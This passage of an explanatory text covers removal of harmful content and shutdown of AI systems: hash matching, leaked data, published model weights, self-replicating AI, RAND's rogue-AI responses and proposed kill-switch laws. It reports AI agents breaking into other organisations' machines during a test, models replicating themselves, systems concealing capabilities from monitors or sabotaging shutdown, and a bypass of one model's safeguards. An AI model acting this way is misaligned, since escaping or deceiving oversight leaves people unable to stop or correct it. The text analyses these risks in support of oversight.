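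Grok was producing 190 sexualised images a minute, so stopping it one day earlier would have prevented about 270,000 of them. Checking each request before Grok made the image could have prevented nearly all of them, since X controlled both the model and the platform it posted on.

### The 48-hour rule and hash matching

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made with AI. It gave online platforms a year to set up a process for removal requests. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The removal duty was not yet in force when Grok posted its images.

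The 48 hours start with the request, so the victim has to find the image first. If someone posts a picture on Monday and the victim finds and reports it on Thursday, the platform can remove it on Saturday, five days after it was posted, and still meet the deadline. Some services, such as email, are exempt, and a foreign website may ignore the law. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the deadline encourages platforms to remove lawful material without checking it, and that the act gives the person who posted it no way to appeal.

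Platforms look for copies of a picture by comparing hashes, short codes that software calculates from the file. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single dot in the picture changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash describes the picture's visual pattern, so similar pictures get similar codes. The platform chooses how different two codes may be and still count as a match. A looser setting catches more cropped or recoloured copies but also blocks more innocent pictures.

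StopNCII, a British service for adults, lets people calculate a hash of a picture on their own phone or computer. The service shares the hash with participating companies, but the picture never leaves the device. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children offers a similar service for images of people under 18.

Removing posts one at a time resembles the blacklist in *Internet Quarantine*, because every new copy needs another report. Hash matching resembles the content filter, because one hash can block later uploads wherever a company uses it. Like the filter, it fails where companies don't take part and when a copy has been changed. A new AI-generated fake of the same person is a different picture with a different hash, so the old hash won't block it.

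Matching greatly reduced the number of people who saw the livestreamed attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, although it did not eliminate the video. Facebook received its first report of the video 12 minutes after the broadcast had ended, when people had viewed it about 4,000 times. In the next 24 hours the company removed 1.5 million copies. Its software blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, and the other 300,000 got onto the site before Facebook removed them. Users had edited the video into more than 800 visibly different versions, so the company had to keep adding new hashes.

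### Leaked personal data

Takedown works best against harms that grow with the number of viewers, and less well when a single remaining copy is enough. Suppose 50 people have copies of a secret file and each deletes it with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. On average only 2.5 copies remain. But the chance that all 50 are gone is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08,

or 8 per cent. If the harm is embarrassment, removing 95 per cent of the copies may prevent most of it. If the file contains an address that a violent former partner is looking for, the last few copies may matter as much as all the others.

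In October 2020 a blackmailer began publishing patients' therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, on a hidden website. He had taken the records of about 33,000 people, probably almost two years earlier. After he had posted some of them, the whole database appeared on the site for a few hours, apparently by mistake. He also demanded money from individual patients. A court sentenced him to more than six years in prison in 2024, but the files that others had downloaded could not be recovered by imprisoning him or removing the website.

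Removing AI conversations from search results does not delete copies that people have already saved. In 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT users an option to let search engines find conversations they had shared. Some people ticked it without realising that strangers could then read about their health or their marriages. OpenAI withdrew the option on 31 July and worked with search engines to remove the links. The news site 404 Media then reported that a researcher had already saved almost 100,000 of the conversations.

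Withdrawing the option still prevented new exposure and made the old conversations harder to find. People already in the saved collection now depended on the researcher's willingness to keep their words private.

### Published model weights

A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can monitor requests, change the model's safeguards or switch the model off. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can download the model and run it themselves. The developer can take down its own download page and change the licence for future users, but copies already downloaded keep working.

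Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, somebody posted a link that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing the files. Access controls had delayed the spread by days, and after the leak Meta's decisions affected only the copies it still controlled.

A developer may also discover a reason to withdraw a model long after publishing it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset that had been used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. It recommended that websites stop distributing models based on that version unless the models had safeguards. Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, almost two years after release, but other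 people's copies remained available.

Taking down the main copy of a model makes it harder to find, keeps some casual users away, and can stop companies from building it into new products by accident. It does little against someone who already has a copy. Safeguards trained into published weights are also weak protection against someone able to retrain them.

Publishing a model's weights has benefits, such as letting independent researchers study the model without the developer's permission. A developer can keep some of these benefits and still learn about dangers in time to act. For example, it can offer the model through its own service for several months and publish the weights only if no serious problems appear. During those months the developer can still stop the model effectively, though it won't discover every misuse that becomes possible after publication.

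### An AI system on machines its developer does not control

The hardest case is an AI system that copies itself. It might obtain its own weights, run on computers that belong to others and make further copies. The developer could then switch off all its own machines without stopping the system.

Copying a large model is slower than copying a worm. Slammer's program was 376 bytes and fitted into a single message. A 500-gigabyte model takes about 67 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, and it then needs a machine powerful enough to run it. These limits lengthen the doubling time and reduce the share of vulnerable machines, which gives responders more time. Smaller models take less time to send and can run on less powerful machines. An agent may also spread only its harness (the software around the model) and keep calling the model over the internet. In that case, the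 company serving the model can still cut off every copy at once.

A team at Fudan University in China reported in December 2024 that two openly available models could make running copies of themselves, one in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. The researchers had given the models the task, the tools and a machine with the weights on it, so the trials didn't test whether a model could get these for itself.

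The UK AI Security Institute published a broader test in April 2025. It divided replication into 20 groups of tasks, such as obtaining computing power and model weights. With ten attempts per task, the best model succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the groups, but in only 9 when the institute used the hardest versions of the tasks. Models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent.

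These environments were simplified and had no defenders looking for the copies, so success there does not prove that a model could survive outside. But models have improved considerably since 2025, and the old scores probably understate what current models can do. In the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's agents took control of other organisations' machines, but OpenAI could still end the agents' runs. Axios reported in September 2026 that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

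Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, starts from the assumption that such a system has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He looks at three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice:

| Response | Intended effect | Collateral damage |
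|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics | Destroy the hardware the AI needs | Loss of power, communications and computing, and possible nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the global internet | Keep copies from spreading and coordinating | Disruption of finance, public safety, traffic control and industry |
| Specialised AI tools that spread from machine to machine | Use up the rogue AI's computing power or delete it | Harm to the machines they enter, and the risk of losing control of the tools |

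Using nuclear explosions to disable the AI's computers would take about 150 explosions to expose a tenth of the Earth's land to a strong electromagnetic pulse, by Vermeer's rough estimate. Other countries could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. Buildings would also shield much of the equipment inside, so the pulses might cripple the power grid people depend on while leaving some of the AI's computers working.

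An internet shutdown would reduce *β*, the rate at which each copy makes more in the growth model. It would not remove existing copies, and people would have to find them without using the internet. The shutdown might also fail, because the network has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, with private links and satellites as alternatives. The United States hosts nine of the twelve organisations that run the internet's central address directory, but disabling the directory might not be enough, because other computers keep their own copies of it and an AI might not need it.

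The specialised tools would be meant to raise *ρ*, the rate of removal. Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work than the other two responses, but they are still speculative. A tool independent enough to beat a rogue AI might be hard to control, and the restrictions needed to control it might make it lose. Its makers could include a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it to shut the tool down.

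Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says these would probably be better wherever responders can identify the machines involved. Using them in many countries at once would require governments and companies to agree beforehand on who may order a shutdown and who must carry it out.

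## Laws that require a shutdown capability, and when they allow its use

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have begun to decide in advance who may order an AI system to stop and who must carry out the order. As of December 2026, the American proposals are still bills and recommendations, and the main European rule does not apply yet.

A law that requires a shutdown capability needs a trigger, the condition under which someone may order a shutdown. A harm-based trigger is met only after damage has occurred, such as a certain number of deaths, so the shutdown can prevent only further harm. A warning-based trigger requires only a sign that damage may follow. A shutdown can then prevent the first harm if the sign appears early enough, but some shutdowns will be needless.

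| Law or proposal | What must be stoppable | Who may order the stop | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House bill) | Large commercial AI systems | The Department of Homeland Security | An incident that has occurred, which need not have caused harm |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate bill) | Advanced models sold in the US | The company | The company decides |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, such as hiring software | The person overseeing the system | None fixed |
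| California's recommendations | The most advanced models | State officials, if the company fails to act | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced this bill on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted to pass it before the Congress ended in early January.

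Under the text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the duties apply to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from processing requests
- cut off its users
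- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The bill lists throttling, or slowing the system, among the graduated measures that the department must consider when it writes the detailed rules, along with disabling a single capability and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), includes throttling among the required abilities, but the bill's own list of those abilities does not.

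In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of the four actions, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company itself would carry out the order, because the bill gives officials no direct access to the company's servers. The company would then preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify its compliance.

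A company that lacked the required abilities could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order could face up to $20 million a day. That $20 million is about 15 days' income from the system for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, but about three and a half hours' income for one that earns $50 billion a year. The largest companies could therefore afford to defy an order for some time.

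### Which triggers leave time to prevent harm

The department could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage is the best-known kind of incident, but the bill lists four:

| Covered incident | Kind of trigger | What a stop could still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended conduct by the system causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Harm | Further deaths and damage |
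| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it | Warning | Harm not yet done, if another way of stopping the system works |
| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism | Warning | Whatever it was preparing, if someone discovers the concealment in time |
| The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Either | Depends on how far it has got |

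The words "has occurred" therefore still allow a shutdown before any damage in three of the four cases, because the incident itself can come first. One of the bill's examples of an unintended goal is a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights. A company that stops the system at that point can prevent an escape. Once the system has sent its weights to an outside machine, a shutdown order affects only the original.

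An AI system can do a lot of damage before it reaches the harm threshold. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, and an AI system losing money at that rate would take ten minutes to reach the $100 million threshold. Officials would then have to establish the size of the loss and link it to unintended conduct while the losses continued.

The concealment trigger could come much earlier, but it gives the department no grounds for an order until somebody discovers what the system is hiding. Axios reports that Anthropic tested the monitor described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 against 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight attacks every time.

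Information would also reach the department slowly, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's agents copied private source code from Hugging Face 44 hours after their first upload, so even a report two days after that upload would have come too late to prevent the loss. To prevent fast harms, a company has to stop its own system without waiting for an order.

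### The two incidents behind the bill

Lieu's office said the bill would address the problems caused by two incidents in the summer of 2026, but the bill's wording might not have allowed an order in either incident.

The first was the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a reasonable case too. Broadband Breakfast also questions whether the bill would apply, because OpenAI had not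 released one of the models and the bill is aimed at systems that companies offer to others.

The draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably the intruders, so the drafters could not have had the attack in mind when they wrote the exclusion. Some exclusion makes sense because testers try to make models resist shutdown, and companies might test less if every success counted as an incident. Congress could still protect testing by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

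The second incident began with a warning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

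Lieu (2026) concludes in *AI is already too powerful* that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Officials had used a trade rule with no defined thresholds and no intermediate steps. The episode supports his point about preparing in advance, because a limited order became a total shutdown when the company had no means of carrying out anything narrower. But a person getting around a safeguard doesn't clearly fit any of the bill's four incidents. If the same report came in again, Homeland Security might have to wait for something worse, or the government could fall back on export law.

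### Stops left to companies and users

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler rule, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. One objection blocks such a request but doesn't defeat the bill.

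Leaving the shutdown decision to the company allows a very early stop, because the company can act on a faint warning without proving anything to an official. But the company must be willing to use the switch. In June 2026, responders at OpenAI had a warning and the power to stop the ExploitGym test, and they let it continue.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act lets the people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system stop it. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and assessing a person's credit. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They can do this on suspicion alone, without a government order or a minimum amount of damage.

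Reaching a safe state can take more than shutting the system down, as with the hospital's scan-sorting model. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires, in most cases, that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The EU had planned to apply these duties from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to OpenAI's test agents even if it had been in force.

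The UK government rejected an amendment on AI shutdown from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends that organisations always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent, but this remains advice.

### California's change of position

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the reporting duty is largely harm-based, covering deaths, injuries and catastrophic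 risks that have materialised. The law counts an event as a catastrophe if it causes 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, or involves chemical or biological weapons.

Newsom returned to the idea after the attacks of summer 2026. His order of 18 September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), told state agencies to report by 16 November on whether requiring a kill switch, with ongoing verification by independent organisations, was feasible and likely to work. The order itself does not require anyone to build one.

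The agencies' report recommends letting officials act on warning signs. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime.

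*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes a California proposal that would let the state step in only if a company refused or was unable to contain the problem. Companies would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, covering training runs and agents as well as public access, so a dangerous model could be stopped before its release. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe.

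California may also try to act before a dangerous system exists. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Such a cap belongs on the left, preventive side of the bow-tie diagram, well before an emergency shutdown.

None of this is law. Legislators could begin proposing bills on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through after he takes office in January. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override the plan soon and considers a court challenge the greater risk.

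### Is there anything to switch off?

The House bill and California's plan both require a company to achieve a result and leave the method largely to the company. Neither depends on a single off switch, which critics say a modern AI system doesn't have. Some tools already offer several ways to stop a system. Axios describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then block the agent's credentials. The company claims that an agent cannot evade it.

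This criticism is partly right, because a company may not know everything it has to stop. In July 2026 OpenAI's staff reported that all work with one family of models had stopped, but six days later they found another version running. If the government had ordered that shutdown, OpenAI could have wrongly confirmed, in good faith, that it was complete.

Regular drills are the best answer because they show how long it takes to find every copy and whether the shutdown mechanism still works. Suppose the mechanism develops a hidden fault once every five years on average. A yearly test that always finds the fault leaves a 10 per cent chance that the mechanism is broken when someone needs it, by the formula used for the pressure valve, and a monthly test leaves less than 1 per cent. California's plan includes regular independent tests. The House bill requires a check only after a real shutdown order.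 It also doesn't count a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company could find out in an emergency that its switch was broken and owe no penalty.

Copies of a model on other people's machines are harder to shut down, because an order to the developer has no effect on copies it doesn't control. California's report acknowledges that such models are difficult to disable, according to Al Bayan. The House bill exempts personal and academic use. One possible solution is AI chips that run only with valid authorisation, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024. Officials could then stop a copy without first taking control of the machine's software. Axios notes that existing versions of the technology would need protection against sophisticated tampering, and that countries with access to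 the chips would have to coordinate. Until then this criticism stands, but it doesn't justify leaving a company without a way to shut down the models it runs itself.

### Needless stops and political misuse

Rand Paul, who worries about services that depend on AI, asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds would exclude most such software, but a prescription tool that runs on a covered model would stop when the model did. The bill directs the department to consider backups and the risk to critical infrastructure. It also requires companies to notify users, but only after an order has been made, which is too late to set up a fallback.

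Graduated orders reduce the harm from acting on false warnings, as read-only access did for the invoice agent. But disabling a single capability doesn't help when officials can't tell which capability is dangerous, or when the system can do the damage using others.

Officials could also use a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike. Under the House bill, one member of the president's cabinet would decide after consulting two other officials of the same administration. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, and the department would have to report each order to Congress. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

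The broad definition of losing control adds to this danger. Read literally, it covers any goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. AI agents often do small things that nobody asked for, so officials could find a qualifying incident in almost any week. The requirement that an order be proportionate should rule out a shutdown over a trivial incident, but the department would judge proportionality first, and a court would consider it only later.

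California's proposed standard of compelling evidence and the duty to lift an order once the danger has passed give companies more protection against wrongful orders. Some risk remains, because an order quick enough to prevent harm may have to take effect before a judge has seen the evidence. The legislature could limit the damage by making an order lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extends it.
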